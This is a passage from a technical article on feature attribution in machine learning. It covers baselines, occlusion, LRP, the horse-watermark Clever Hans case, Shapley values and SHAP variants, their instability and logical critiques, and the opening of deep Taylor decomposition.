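# Explaining predictions with Shapley values and deep Taylor decomposition, beyond heatmaps and beyond neural networks

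## What does an attribution say, and what does a heatmap leave out?

Feature attribution techniques divide a machine learning model's prediction among its inputs. If a bank's model gives a loan applicant a low score, an attribution lists how many points came from the applicant's income, how many from existing debts, and so on. These techniques belong to explainable AI, the field that tries to make the decisions of complex models understandable to people. They matter most for models such as deep neural networks, which people can't understand by reading their parameters. Most people encounter attributions as heatmaps, which colour each pixel of an image, or each word of a text, by its score. Shapley values and deep Taylor decomposition provide most of the theoretical justification for these scores. Shapley values are a rule from game theory for sharing out a joint payoff, and deep Taylor decomposition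 applies Taylor expansion, a method from calculus, neuron by neuron.

*Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* (Samek, Montavon and colleagues, 2020) treats a trained model as a fixed function f that takes a list of numbers x₁, x₂, and so on, called features, and returns one number, the score. The features might be clinical measurements or the brightness of pixels. In a classifier, the score is the amount of evidence for a class, and the decision depends on whether that score passes a threshold or is higher than the scores of the other classes.

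An attribution for one input is a second list of numbers, R₁, R₂ and so on, one per feature. Each number is positive if the feature raised the score and negative if it lowered it. Samek and colleagues describe a small neural network that estimates the strength of concrete. It predicted low strength for one sample. According to the attribution, the small amount of cement and below-average age lowered the prediction, and the large amount of blast furnace slag partly offset them.

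These numbers describe the model's arithmetic. They don't show that more cement would have made the sample stronger, or even that the model has the chemistry right. The survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) separates attribution from explanation, a broader category that also includes counterfactuals, rules and typical examples. It also separates attribution from causal effect, the change in a prediction when someone intervenes on a feature from outside. Most attribution methods compute associations relative to a chosen reference, and these are causal only under assumptions that people rarely state and that hold even less often.

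### A linear model in numbers

Suppose a model with two features, f = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, has weights w₁ = 3 and w₂ = −2. For the input x₁ = 2, x₂ = 1, the output is 6 − 2 = 4. The obvious attribution is R₁ = 6 and R₂ = −2. These scores add up to the output, a property called conservation (also called completeness or efficiency). Without it, attribution scores can still rank the features, but they can't be read as shares of the prediction.

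The first feature's contribution of 6 points is measured relative to an input in which x₁ is zero. This reference input is called the baseline, and zero is only one possible choice. Suppose instead that the baseline is a typical case with x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 1. The model's output there is 1, so the difference to explain is 4 − 1 = 3. Now R₁ = 3 × (2 − 1) = 3 and R₂ = −2 × (1 − 1) = 0. Conservation still holds, but the second feature now contributes nothing, although neither the model nor the input has changed.

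Both answers are correct, but to different questions. If x₂ is debt, the first attribution gives how much this applicant's debt lowers the model's output compared with having no debt, and the second gives how much it lowers the output compared with owing what everybody else owes. An attribution reported without its baseline is therefore incomplete. The choice of baseline is less clear for images, since a black or grey pixel also depicts something and no value plainly stands for "nothing here". Longo, Brcic and colleagues (2023) count sensitivity to settings such as the baseline among the major technical limitations of attribution methods in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) 2.0*.

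### Two ways to get the scores

Occlusion, the most direct method, removes a feature, runs the model again and records the change in output, Rᵢ = f(x) − f(x without feature i). In the linear model, setting x₁ to zero takes the output from 4 to −2, so R₁ = 6, and setting x₂ to zero takes it from 4 to 6, so R₂ = −2. For photographs, the method covers a patch instead of a single pixel. Samek and colleagues slid a square of 32 by 32 pixels across each image in steps of 16. Occlusion needs only the model's outputs, so it works even on a model run by somebody else as an online service. It is slow because every patch requires another run. On VGG-16, a standard image network, they obtained 2.4 occlusion heatmaps per second, against about 204 with layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes the output back through the network in one sweep. The covered patch can also create visual artefacts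 that affect the model's output. Conservation can fail badly too. If a model returns the larger of its two inputs and both are 1, removing either one leaves the output at 1, so occlusion gives both features a score of zero and leaves the whole output unexplained.

Gradient times input starts with the gradient of f, which lists how fast the output changes when one nudges each feature a little. These slopes measure sensitivity, not contribution, since the output may be very sensitive to a feature that is absent from this input. Multiplying each slope by the feature's value (or by its distance from the baseline) corrects for that, so Rᵢ = xᵢ × ∂f/∂xᵢ. In the linear model, the slopes are 3 and −2 and the values are 2 and 1, so the scores are again 6 and −2. Samek and colleagues show that for linear models of this kind, with zero as the baseline, occlusion of single features, Shapley values and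 a Taylor expansion all give the same scores. The methods give different scores when the model is nonlinear. In deep networks, the slopes also become erratic. When the same researchers fed VGG-16 successive video frames of an athlete lifting a barbell, the gradient of the "barbell" score fluctuated much faster than the score itself, and an explanation built on such a gradient is noisy too.

Experiments also show the difference between sensitivity and contribution. In *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) trained networks to play the Atari game Breakout, in which good players dig a tunnel through the side of a brick wall so that the ball bounces around behind it. LRP assigned increasing relevance to the tunnel as training went on. Plain gradients gave the tunnel no weight at any stage. They were largest around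 the ball, at the positions where its presence would most change the predicted score.

### The horse and the watermark

*Analyzing Classifiers* (Bach, Montavon and colleagues, 2015) compared two models on PASCAL VOC 2007, a benchmark of 9,963 photographs labelled with twenty kinds of object. One was a deep neural network, and the other was a Fisher vector classifier, an older design that condenses the statistics of many small image regions into one long vector and applies a linear classifier to it. The network was much better overall, with a mean average precision (a measure of how well a model ranks the right images above the wrong ones) of 72.12% against 59.99%. On horses, however, the two were nearly level, at 81.60% and 80.45%. From those two scores alone, a reader could conclude that both models had learned what a horse looks like.

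The researchers computed the heatmaps with LRP. The network's heatmap highlighted the horse and its rider, while the Fisher vector model's highlighted the lower left corner of the picture, which contained a small copyright tag. Lapuschkin and colleagues found similar tags in about a fifth of the benchmark's horse images. Samek and colleagues report that the tags had gone unnoticed for almost a decade.

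Lapuschkin and colleagues then erased the tag, and the Fisher vector model no longer recognised the horse, while the network's prediction stayed the same. They also placed a sports car on a green meadow. The Fisher vector model correctly classified this image as not containing a horse, but after they added the tag, it classified the image as a horse.

Researchers call this a Clever Hans effect, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic around 1900 but was picking up the answers from the questioner's reactions. The same model also recognised boats mostly by the water under them, and when the researchers showed it a shipwreck on dry land, it predicted an aeroplane. Samek and Müller (2019), in *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, describe the model as the winning method of the PASCAL VOC competition. That type of model did win, but the researchers had trained the copy that relied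 on the watermark themselves, using a public toolkit, so it was not strictly the winning entry.

The heatmap showed only where the evidence was. A person had to recognise the copyright tag in the corner, and only the edited images established that the model depended on it. Still, without the heatmap nobody would have known what to edit, and a bigger test set from the same source would not have helped, because the test images had the tags too. The flaw was also easy to spot in a heatmap, because the tag was compact, stayed in one place and was obviously not part of a horse. A model that relied on a faint colour cast over the whole photograph would probably have produced a diffuse heatmap that was not very informative.

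### The limits named in 2019

Samek and Müller ended their overview with a list of what such methods could not yet do, starting with relations between features. A heatmap is "first-order" because it shows which features mattered, but not whether each mattered on its own or only in combination with others. Suppose one model computes x₁ + x₂ and another computes 2x₁x₂, and both receive the input x₁ = 1, x₂ = 1 with a baseline of zero. Both return 2. Any method that conserves the output and treats interchangeable features alike must assign 1 to each feature in both models, so the heatmaps are identical. But if x₁ is set to zero, the first model returns 1 and the second returns 0. Samek and Müller had brain imaging in mind, where a neuroscientist wants to find groups of regions that act together on a task but gets a map of important single points.

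This limit persists. *Community Detection on Model Explanation Graphs for Explainable AI* (2025) calls attribution for single instances still the field's dominant paradigm, and notes that it does not directly show how features jointly influence predictions across a population. According to *Aumann-SHAP* (2026), every main family of attribution methods can mask interactions. Methods that score pairs of features have existed for years, so the problem now seems to persist partly because people don't use them by default.

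Heatmaps also sit at a low level of abstraction. They mark pixels, and readers can easily make mistakes when they turn those pixels into objects and reasons. In an example from Longo and colleagues, a heatmap highlights the teeth of a twenty-year-old as evidence for "young adult". The heatmap would be the same whether the evidence was the whiteness of the teeth or the smile. Samek and colleagues met a similar puzzle in a model that estimates age from faces, and got further by comparing heatmaps across photographs of one man whose smile varied in intensity. They found that broad smiles counted against the class "60 and over". This comparison relied on people knowing what a smile is. Readers have much less knowledge of this kind to draw on when the input is a time series from a dozen sensors or a long biological sequence.

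In 2019 the field also had no formal, generally agreed definition of an explanation. Without one, nobody can settle whether a user should get the scores 6 and −2 from one of the baselines above or 3 and 0 from the other. Samek and Müller saw first steps toward a definition in the Taylor approach and in axioms, which are properties such as conservation that any acceptable explanation should have. The later review by Samek and colleagues lists Shapley values and deep Taylor decomposition as principled frameworks, along with questions that neither had settled. One is whether an explanation should cover everything the model reacts to near this input or only what is present in it. Another is whether, when one input variable causes another, both belong in the explanation or only the cause. Nobody can collect correct explanations to check the methods against either, because writing them down would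 require already understanding the model.

The last item was the use of explanations beyond visualisation, which Samek and Müller called a "wide open challenge". They hoped to feed explanations back into model optimisation to improve a model's performance or reduce its complexity. The horse classifier shows why this would be useful, since knowing about the watermark does not by itself repair the model.

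### The programme that followed

Samek and colleagues turned much of this list into a programme of four extensions. To go beyond heatmaps, they attribute a prediction to pairs or larger sets of features. To go beyond deep networks, they use a method called neuralization, which rewrites other models, such as clustering algorithms, as equivalent neural networks without retraining. To go beyond output neurons, they choose more carefully which quantity to explain. In a photograph of a passenger car and a locomotive, both raise the network's raw score for "passenger car", but the locomotive counts against that class when the quantity explained is its odds against all the others. To go beyond individual predictions, they pool or cluster the heatmaps of a whole dataset.

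The programme had a public launch of sorts in July 2020 at *XXAI*, a workshop at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML). Its organisers grouped the topics slightly differently, into explaining models other than deep classifiers, explaining in forms other than heatmaps, and "explaining beyond explaining", by which they meant improving and verifying models and gaining insights. Revised and extended papers from the workshop appeared in 2022 in the open-access book *xxAI*, edited by Holzinger, Goebel and colleagues. Fraunhofer HHI (2022), the Berlin institute where Samek heads the AI department, presented the book as a step from explaining a model's decisions towards making the model more robust and efficient.

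Samek and Müller wrote the list of limits, co-wrote the review and co-edited the book, and LRP comes from their circle. The review acknowledges this, calling its point of view "slightly biased". Because the same people identified the gaps and proposed many of the ways to fill them, tests by outsiders are worth more than usual.

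## How do Shapley values divide a prediction among features?

Lloyd Shapley introduced his rule for sharing a joint payoff in 1951, as part of cooperative game theory, the study of what groups of players can achieve together. Sharing the payoff is difficult because what each player adds depends on who is already in the group. For example, a goalkeeper adds much more to a football team that has none than to one that already has one. Shapley's solution is to add the players one at a time, record how much the total rises with each, and average each player's rises over every possible order of joining. To explain a prediction, researchers treat the features as the players and the model's output as the payoff.

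### The formula

Let N be the set of all d features and S any subset of them, which game theorists call a coalition. The value function v(S) is the model's output when only the features in S are known. The Shapley value of feature i, usually written φᵢ, is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ],

where the sum runs over every coalition S that does not contain i. The right-hand bracket is the feature's marginal contribution, meaning how much the output changes when i joins S. The fraction is the share of all orders in which exactly the members of S come before i. With three features there are six orders. Feature i comes first in two of them and last in two, so the empty coalition and the coalition of both other features each get a weight of 1/3. The two one-member coalitions get 1/6 each.

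Shapley values handle the model on which occlusion failed, which returns the larger of its two inputs. If both inputs are 1 and missing inputs count as zero, the first feature added raises the output from 0 to 1, and the second leaves it unchanged. Each feature comes first in half of the orders, so each gets a Shapley value of 1/2.

*Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (Lundberg, Erion and Lee, 2018) shows why averaging over orders matters, using a decision tree that returns a disease risk of 80 for a patient with both fever and cough, and 0 for everyone else. If the four combinations of symptoms are equally common, the average risk is 20, which leaves 60 points to divide between the two symptoms of a patient with both. Learning about the fever first raises the expected risk from 20 to 40, and learning about the cough then raises it to 80. In the reverse order,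 the cough adds 20 and the fever adds 40. Averaging over the two orders gives each symptom 30 points.

Now suppose a second tree makes the same predictions as the first but adds 10 points whenever the patient has a cough. The Shapley values become 35 for cough and 30 for fever. An older method for trees used only the order in which the tree checks the features. The first tree checks fever first, so this method gives cough 40 points. The second tree checks cough first, so cough gets only 25, even though the second tree relies on it more. When Lundberg and colleagues showed the first tree to 34 people recruited online and asked them to divide the 60 points, the most common answer was an equal split.

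### Four axioms and one solution

Shapley proved that only one rule satisfies the following four axioms. Efficiency, or conservation, requires the scores to sum to v(N) − v(∅), where ∅ is the empty coalition. Symmetry requires equal scores for two features that make the same difference to every coalition. Linearity requires that when one value function is the sum of two others, each feature's score is the sum of its scores under those two. The null player axiom requires a score of zero for a feature that never changes v.

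The proof that the axioms determine the scores starts with a game whose value is 1 if all members of a particular group of players are present and 0 otherwise. Everybody outside the group is a null player and gets zero. The members are interchangeable, so they get equal shares, which add up to 1 by efficiency. The axioms therefore determine every score in this game. Every value function with v(∅) = 0 is a weighted sum of such games, so linearity determines its scores too.

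*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced the name SHAP, for Shapley additive explanations, and argued that three other properties uniquely determine Shapley values. Local accuracy is again efficiency, missingness gives absent features a score of zero, and consistency means that a feature's score never falls when the model changes so that the feature has a larger effect. *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) gave a counterexample to the uniqueness claim. In it, a model multiplies three features, each equal to 1 in the input and usually 0 elsewhere, and the scoring procedure always adds the features in the same order. This procedure has all three properties but gives almost all the credit to the last feature. Requiring symmetry as well rules out this procedure and repairs the claim.

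Their more serious objection is that the axioms describe v, while a user wants to know about the model f. A feature that never changes v scores zero, but a feature that the model ignores may still change v, because v also depends on the method used to fill in missing features. Sundararajan and Najmi conclude that the freedom to choose this method makes the uniqueness result meaningless. That seems slightly too strong, since the result holds for any given v. But the choice of v can change the scores a great deal, and the axioms don't determine which v to use.

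### What it means for a feature to be missing

Most models cannot run with some of their inputs blank, so a value function has to put something in the gaps. There are three common choices:

- With a fixed baseline, each missing feature takes its baseline value.
- The interventional choice, also called marginal, takes the missing values from a randomly chosen row of the data and averages the output over many such rows. The known features keep their values throughout.
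- The conditional choice averages only over cases that match the input on the known features.

According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, the interventional and conditional choices agree only when the features are independent of each other, which real features rarely are.

An example in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) shows how much the choice matters. The model is f(x₁, x₂) = x₁, so its output does not depend on x₂. In the data, x₂ always equals x₁, and each is 0 or 1 with equal probability. The input to explain is (1, 1), for which the output is 1.

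| How missing features are filled | v(∅) | v({1}) | v({2}) | v({1, 2}) | φ₁ | φ₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero baseline | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Interventional | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Conditional | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The zero baseline leaves a difference of 1 to explain, and the other two choices leave 0.5, because the average output is 0.5. The interventional choice gives all of that 0.5 to x₁. Under the conditional choice, x₂ = 1 implies x₁ = 1, so v({2}) is already 1. Whichever feature joins first gets the 0.5, so each gets 0.25 on average, even though the model doesn't use x₂.

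### Should the copy get any credit?

Janzing and colleagues prefer the interventional average to the conditional one. In their view, a model's inputs are the causes of its output, whatever causes what in the outside world. To measure the effect of a cause, one sets it by hand and leaves everything else as it usually is. This is an intervention in Judea Pearl's theory of causality, and applying it to a model's inputs gives the interventional average. Conditioning also counts what one input reveals about the others. They tested both choices on linear models, where they took the right score to be a feature's weight times its distance from its mean. In one experiment, they drew four variables at random from a dataset of smartphone movement recordings, trained a linear model to predict one from the other three, and repeated this 1,000 times. The conditional scores were further from the right scores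 than the interventional ones were.

Sundararajan and Najmi found the same problem in a linear model of diabetes progression, trained on data from 442 patients. Seven of its ten features had a weight of zero, yet their conditional scores were not zero. Sparse data make the problem worse. If no other patient has exactly the same value for any feature, such as body mass index or blood pressure, each feature alone identifies the patient. The first feature to join then gets the whole difference, and averaging over all orders gives every feature the same score. When Sundararajan and Najmi added a tiny amount of noise to the diabetes data, all ten features, including sex, received equal scores. Counting near matches as matches helps, but the scores then depend on how close a match must be.

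Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020) argue for the conditional choice in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*. Their main objection to the interventional choice is that mixing values from different rows creates impossible inputs. *Asymmetric Shapley values* (2019) points out that in census data it can produce a never-married person whose relationship status is "husband". The model was not trained on such people, so its output for them could be almost anything, and that output still goes into the average.

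To show the danger, Frye and colleagues trained a neural network on census data to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000. They then fine-tuned a copy with a penalty for depending on sex. The copy made the same predictions as the original on 98.5% of the data. Its average interventional score for sex was zero, but the two models had similar conditional scores. An auditor who looked only at the interventional score would have approved a model that treated men and women much as before. *Threading the Needle of On and Off-Manifold Value Functions for Shapley Explanations* (2022) describes how someone could exploit this weakness by changing a model only on unrealistic inputs to change its explanations.

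Frye and colleagues also ran a test with artificial data. Each of the 10,000 points had 20 features. These features normally agreed, but in 1% of the points the first five took the opposite value. A standard outlier detector found all of these outliers. They counted an explanation as wrong unless those five features received the five highest scores. A quarter of the interventional explanations were wrong when the data had very little noise, and two-thirds were wrong at the highest noise level. Conditional explanations had a much lower error rate at every noise level.

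These experiments can't settle the dispute, because each side tested the scores against a standard that fits its own question. Janzing and colleagues compared scores with the model's weights, and Frye and colleagues compared them with the process that generated the outliers. Both sides also seem worried about the same fact. When two features carry the same information, a model can use one and ignore the other. Sundararajan and Najmi warn that conditional scores may then convince an auditor that the model uses the ignored feature. Frye and colleagues warn that interventional scores may hide the model's dependence on the information in that feature, which the model gets from the other one. Both warnings are correct. Interventional scores suit someone asking whether the model's calculation uses the column for sex, and conditional scores suit someone asking whether its predictions reflect sex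 by any route.

Sundararajan and Najmi prefer a fixed baseline. They add two axioms and prove a uniqueness result that applies to the model itself. One axiom makes scores independent of units such as Celsius or Fahrenheit. The other requires that, in a model whose output never falls as a feature rises, the feature's score doesn't fall either. A fixed baseline can also fit the explanation to its reader. For somebody refused a loan, the baseline can have the applicant's own age, so that age scores zero and the explanation covers only what the applicant could change. However, somebody must choose the baseline, and readers must keep it in mind. A fixed baseline can also create unrealistic inputs, such as photographs with scattered black pixels. Where no baseline stands out, Sundararajan and Najmi suggest averaging over baselines drawn from the data, which is the interventional choice.

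In SHAP, Lundberg and Lee defined v as a conditional average but approximated it with the interventional one, assuming that the features are independent. *shapr* (2025), which describes a software package for conditional Shapley values, warns that this approximation produces misleading conclusions when features depend strongly on each other. Janzing and colleagues argue that the interventional average is the right quantity, and that replacing it with a closer estimate of the conditional one makes the scores worse. In practice, a chart labelled "SHAP values" often shows interventional scores, even when the text beside it cites the conditional theory. Computing conditional scores requires estimating how each feature depends on every combination of the others. This is still an open problem, which *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) tries to solve with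 large models pretrained on tables.

### How to compute the scores

With d features there are 2ᵈ coalitions. Twenty features give about a million, and if each coalition needs an average over 100 rows of data, one explanation takes about 100 million runs of the model. With more than a couple of dozen features, an exact calculation is usually impossible unless the model has special structure.

Permutation sampling is the simplest way to approximate Shapley values. It draws a random order, adds the features one by one, records each change in output, and averages each feature's changes over as many orders as compute allows. Each order needs only d + 1 values of v. The changes within an order add up to v(N) − v(∅), so conservation holds exactly even after a single draw. The individual scores are still noisy when only a few of the d! possible orders are sampled.

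KernelSHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced, turns the calculation into a regression. It fits a linear model that predicts v(S) from a list of which features are in S, with one coefficient per feature. The coefficients are exactly the Shapley values if the regression includes every coalition and gives each one the weight

(d − 1) / [ C(d, |S|) × |S| × (d − |S|) ],

where C(d, |S|) is the number of coalitions of that size. The weight is infinite for the empty and the full coalition, so the fitted model must match both of them exactly, and that guarantees conservation. With ten features, a coalition of one has a weight of 0.1 and a coalition of five has about 0.0014. Very small and nearly complete coalitions therefore matter most. In the model that returns the larger of two inputs, each single feature predicts an output of 1, but the two coefficients must add up to 1. The best compromise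 is 1/2 each, the same as before. KernelSHAP saves time by sampling coalitions instead of using all of them. Lundberg and Lee found that it needed fewer model runs than estimating each feature's score separately, for similar accuracy.

Both shortcuts work for any model because they only need its outputs. Random forests and gradient-boosted trees, which add up or average the outputs of many decision trees, are among the most common models for tabular data. Lundberg and colleagues developed a better method for them, called TreeSHAP. To compute v(S) for a tree, TreeSHAP follows the branches from the top. Where the tree splits on a known feature, it takes the branch that matches the input. Where the feature is missing, it follows both branches and weights them by the number of training examples that went each way.

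Doing this separately for every coalition would still take exponential time. TreeSHAP instead goes through the tree once and tracks, for each coalition size, what proportion of coalitions reaches each leaf, because the Shapley weights depend on size. For T trees with at most L leaves and depth D over M features, the running time falls from the order of T·L·2ᴹ to T·L·D². Because Shapley values are linear, a feature's score for the whole model is the sum of its scores for the individual trees. A model with 1,000 trees of depth 10 and 100 features took 0.08 seconds to explain. Lundberg and colleagues also added the algorithm to the popular boosted-tree packages XGBoost and LightGBM, and extended it to score pairs of features.

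TreeSHAP computes exact scores for its own value function, which is neither properly conditional nor interventional. Lundberg told Sundararajan and Najmi by email that TreeSHAP assumes "the distribution generated by the tree". Frye and colleagues found that its results roughly followed interventional scores but favoured features that the trees split on early. In the copied-feature example, x₁ and x₂ are always equal, so a tree could split on either, and TreeSHAP would give the whole half point to whichever one the tree used. Janzing and colleagues noted in 2019 that the SHAP software's tree explainer had switched to the interventional value function.

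### How much do the scores change from one run to the next?

A Shapley value has one exact value once the model, the input and the value function are fixed, but software that relies on sampling can return a different number each time. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a refused loan. One run of SHAP listed the amount of credit, existing credit lines and the loan's duration as the top three reasons. Another run, on the same model and applicant, listed savings, the checking account and credit history.

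To find out how common this is, they used four datasets. Two had about 45,000 rows each (a census income dataset and Give Me Some Credit, a set of loan records), and two were small (988 German credit applicants and 392 patients in a diabetes dataset). They trained five types of model on each, from single decision trees to FT-Transformer, a neural network for tables. For each prediction they ran SHAP five times, each time drawing 100 background rows, a common number in SHAP's tutorials, to fill in missing features. They then compared all ten pairs of runs, and counted a pair as disagreeing if the two top-three lists differed by more than a threshold, which they set by simulating rankings that scatter randomly around a shared order.

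With randomly drawn background rows and KernelSHAP, disagreement was highest for FT-Transformer, at 24% of pairs on census income, 28% on German credit, 30% on diabetes and 49% on Give Me Some Credit. On Give Me Some Credit, the top feature differed in 42.9% of pairs, so swaps between third and fourth place don't explain all of the disagreement. On German credit and diabetes, the usual top feature kept its place in about 96–97% of runs. Confident predictions did not reliably have stable explanations.

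The scores themselves changed very little. When Hwang and colleagues measured the distance between two lists of scores instead of comparing ranks, the share of pairs above the threshold rounded to 0%. This is probably because several features often have nearly equal scores, so a small change is enough to reorder them. A regulator or rejected applicant who gets only "the top three reasons" sees the ranking, which is the least reliable part of the result, and can't tell how close the scores were.

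Retraining the model with a different random seed also changed the explanations. On the two small datasets, retraining generally had a larger effect than redrawing the background rows, and on the two large ones it had a smaller effect. Hwang and colleagues caution that their seeds did not control every source of randomness inside SHAP, so some of the variation they saw with the model fixed may not come from the background rows.

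Some users replace the background rows with a few cluster centres computed by K-means. Explanations then hardly vary between runs, but they can differ consistently from those based on all the training data. On Give Me Some Credit, 78% to 90% of the explanations had a top-three list that differed from the full-data version by more than the disagreement threshold. A compressed background defines a different value function v, and therefore different Shapley values. Using more rows should help, but it is slow. With 100 rows, one run explaining 9,000 predictions took about 24 hours on a data-centre graphics processor. Hwang and colleagues recommend running SHAP several times and reporting how much the results vary.

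### The objection from logic

Joao Marques-Silva, Xuanxiang Huang and colleagues have argued since 2023 that even exact SHAP scores can mislead. They judge a feature's importance differently, using sets of features whose values guarantee the prediction whatever values the other features take. Such a set is an abductive explanation if no feature can be dropped from it without losing the guarantee. A feature is relevant if it belongs to at least one abductive explanation, and irrelevant otherwise.

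Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026), in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, give an example small enough to check by hand. The model has two features, each 0 or 1, and all four inputs are equally likely:

| x₁ | x₂ | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 3/2 |
| 0 | 0 | −1/2 |

The input to explain is (1, 1). Since x₁ = 1 guarantees an output of 1, x₁ is relevant and x₂ is not. For the SHAP scores, v(∅) is the average of all four outputs, 3/4. Knowing only x₁ gives v({1}) = 1, knowing only x₂ gives v({2}) = (1 + 3/2)/2 = 5/4, and knowing both gives 1. Therefore

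φ₁ = ½ [(1 − 3/4) + (1 − 5/4)] = 0,

φ₂ = ½ [(5/4 − 3/4) + (1 − 1)] = 1/4.

Here x₁ determines the output but scores zero, while x₂ makes no difference at this input and gets all the credit. Learning x₁ first raises the expected output by 1/4 and learning it second lowers it by 1/4, so the two contributions cancel. Because the features are independent, the interventional and conditional choices give the same scores, and the earlier dispute doesn't affect this example. A baseline of (0, 0) still ranks x₂ higher, with a score of 1 against 1/2 for x₁.

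*A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that, for any number of variables, there are yes-or-no functions in which an irrelevant feature outranks a relevant one. Some of the group's examples are weaker. In one classifier with three features, the only relevant feature scores 0 and an irrelevant one scores −0.5, but the calculation averages the class labels 0, 1, 4 and 7 as if they were quantities. Létoffé and colleagues also describe models with continuous inputs and outputs, including one without sudden jumps, where the relevant feature still scores zero.

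The group has changed its view of the cause. *Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023) called the whole concept of Shapley values for explainability "fundamentally flawed" and suggested that some coalitions should not count. *The Explanation Game* (2025) instead attributes the problem to the value function and keeps the Shapley formula. The proposed replacement sets v(S) = 1 if the features in S guarantee the prediction, and 0 otherwise. In the example, v({1}) = v({1, 2}) = 1, and v is zero for the other two coalitions, so the scores become 1 for x₁ and 0 for x₂. Létoffé and colleagues report a proof that, with this value function, a feature scores zero exactly when it is irrelevant.

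The new scores omit much of what people use attributions for. Adding a feature to a coalition can never destroy a guarantee, so no score is negative. In the concrete-strength example, the scores could not have shown that blast furnace slag partly offset the lack of cement. For models with numerical outputs, someone also has to decide how small a change in the output to ignore. Checking a guarantee over every possible input is too slow for complex models. The group's software, nuSHAP, can instead check only a sample of inputs, but the guarantee then covers only that sample.

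Létoffé and colleagues compared nuSHAP with SHAP on ten tabular datasets and on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. They measured how well the two methods' lists of top features matched, on a scale from 0 to 1. The average was 0.84 on a small dataset of iris flowers, 0.37 on a census dataset and 0.0 on MNIST. They present this as evidence against SHAP, but the comparison doesn't show which ranking is more useful, because methods that define importance differently should be expected to rank features differently.

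*VARSHAP* (Gajewski, Morzy and colleagues, 2025) replaces the value function for another reason. SHAP fills in missing features from the whole dataset, so a patient's explanation may depend on how the model treats very different patients. VARSHAP changes the missing features only slightly around the input and uses the variance of the output as v(S). It also loses the direction of an effect. In a linear model, features with weights of 3 and −3 get the same score if they vary equally, so the score is closer to a measure of sensitivity than of contribution.

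*Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023) responds to objections that the critics' notion of relevance is arbitrary and that other versions of Shapley values exist. It argues that the notion follows a long tradition in logic, but it mostly leaves baseline versions to future work. Létoffé and colleagues also quote a defence of SHAP based on its record, including discoveries published in leading journals and more than 34,000 citations of Lundberg and Lee by May 2025. They respond that "rigor cannot be established by popularity", which is fair, although the discoveries are stronger evidence for SHAP than the citations.

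A better defence is that zero is the correct score for x₁ given what SHAP measures, which is how much each feature contributed to moving the expected output from 3/4 to 1. The critics call a score misleading when it conflicts with their notion of relevance, but SHAP came with no promise to match that notion. This defence justifies the mathematics but not the usual reading of the scores, because many people take a score of zero to mean that a feature doesn't matter. Létoffé and colleagues go further and want the most significant conclusions drawn with SHAP to be reassessed. Their proofs show that misleading cases exist but not how often they occur in trained models, and *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* lists the distribution of such cases as a subject for further research.

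## How does deep Taylor decomposition trace a prediction back to its inputs?

Shapley values can be computed from a model's outputs alone, but deep Taylor decomposition (DTD) also requires the model's weights and works only on models built in layers, such as neural networks. DTD divides the output among the neurons of the layer below, then divides each neuron's share among the neurons of the layer below that, until it reaches the inputs. The shares are called relevance. The rule for dividing them comes from Taylor expansion, which is easiest to follow when applied to a whole model at once.

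### One expansion for the whole model

A Taylor expansion approximates a function around a reference point x̃. It takes the function's value there and adds, for each feature, the slope at x̃ times the distance from x̃ to the input:

f(x) = f(x̃) + Σᵢ [∂f/∂xᵢ at x̃] × (xᵢ − x̃ᵢ) + higher-order terms.

The products in the sum serve as the scores Rᵢ. In *Explaining NonLinear Classification Decisions with Deep Taylor Decomposition*, Montavon, Bach and colleagues (2015) choose x̃ to be a root point, where f is zero, so that the whole output can be divided among the features. A good root lacks what the model detected but otherwise stays close to the input. If the model detects a building in a photograph, a good root would be the same photograph with the building blurred. Any trees and sky would be identical in both pictures, so they would score zero.

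The higher-order terms mostly involve several features at once, and the technique drops them. They are zero in a linear model, but in the model 2x₁x₂ with input (1, 1), they can make up the whole output, depending on the root. If the root is (0, 0), both slopes are zero there, so both features score zero and the output of 2 is unexplained. If the root is (0, 1), the scores are 2 and 0, and if it is (1, 0), they are 0 and 2.

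Deep networks make matters worse because their gradients are noisy. Samek and colleagues note that, in the worst case, the number of jumps in the gradient grows exponentially with depth. Root points are also hard to find. Finding the nearest one means solving an optimisation problem, which requires many runs of the network, and the search may not reach a solution.

Even a successful search may return a useless root, because deep networks are prone to adversarial examples, which look identical to the original but produce a very different output. An image of 224 by 224 pixels has 50,176 pixels, and tiny changes to many of them can add up to a large effect. If the root is an adversarial example, the difference x − x̃ contains nothing that a person would recognise as the object.

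One shortcut avoids the search in networks of rectified linear units (ReLUs), which most of this theory concerns. Each unit multiplies its inputs by weights, adds them up along with a constant called the bias, and outputs the result if it is positive and zero otherwise. Without biases, halving the network's input halves its output. A point close to the origin, on the line from the origin to x, is therefore almost a root, and the network has the same slopes there as at x. The expansion at that point conserves the output and reduces to gradient times input. However, the point is an almost blank image, far from the input. In *Explaining the Decisions of Convolutional and Recurrent Neural Networks*, Samek, Arras and colleagues attribute spurious negative scores to that distance.

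Montavon and colleagues tested the single Taylor expansion on a small network with 400 hidden neurons. Each image showed two handwritten digits side by side, and the network had to output 100 if one of them was between 0 and 3, and 0 if not. They approximated the root with the nearest point where the output fell below a tenth of its original value. The resulting scores added up to much less than the output, while the scores from deep Taylor decomposition added up to the full output.

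### One expansion per neuron

Montavon and colleagues replace the one difficult expansion with many easy ones. A network small enough to work through by hand has two inputs and two hidden neurons:

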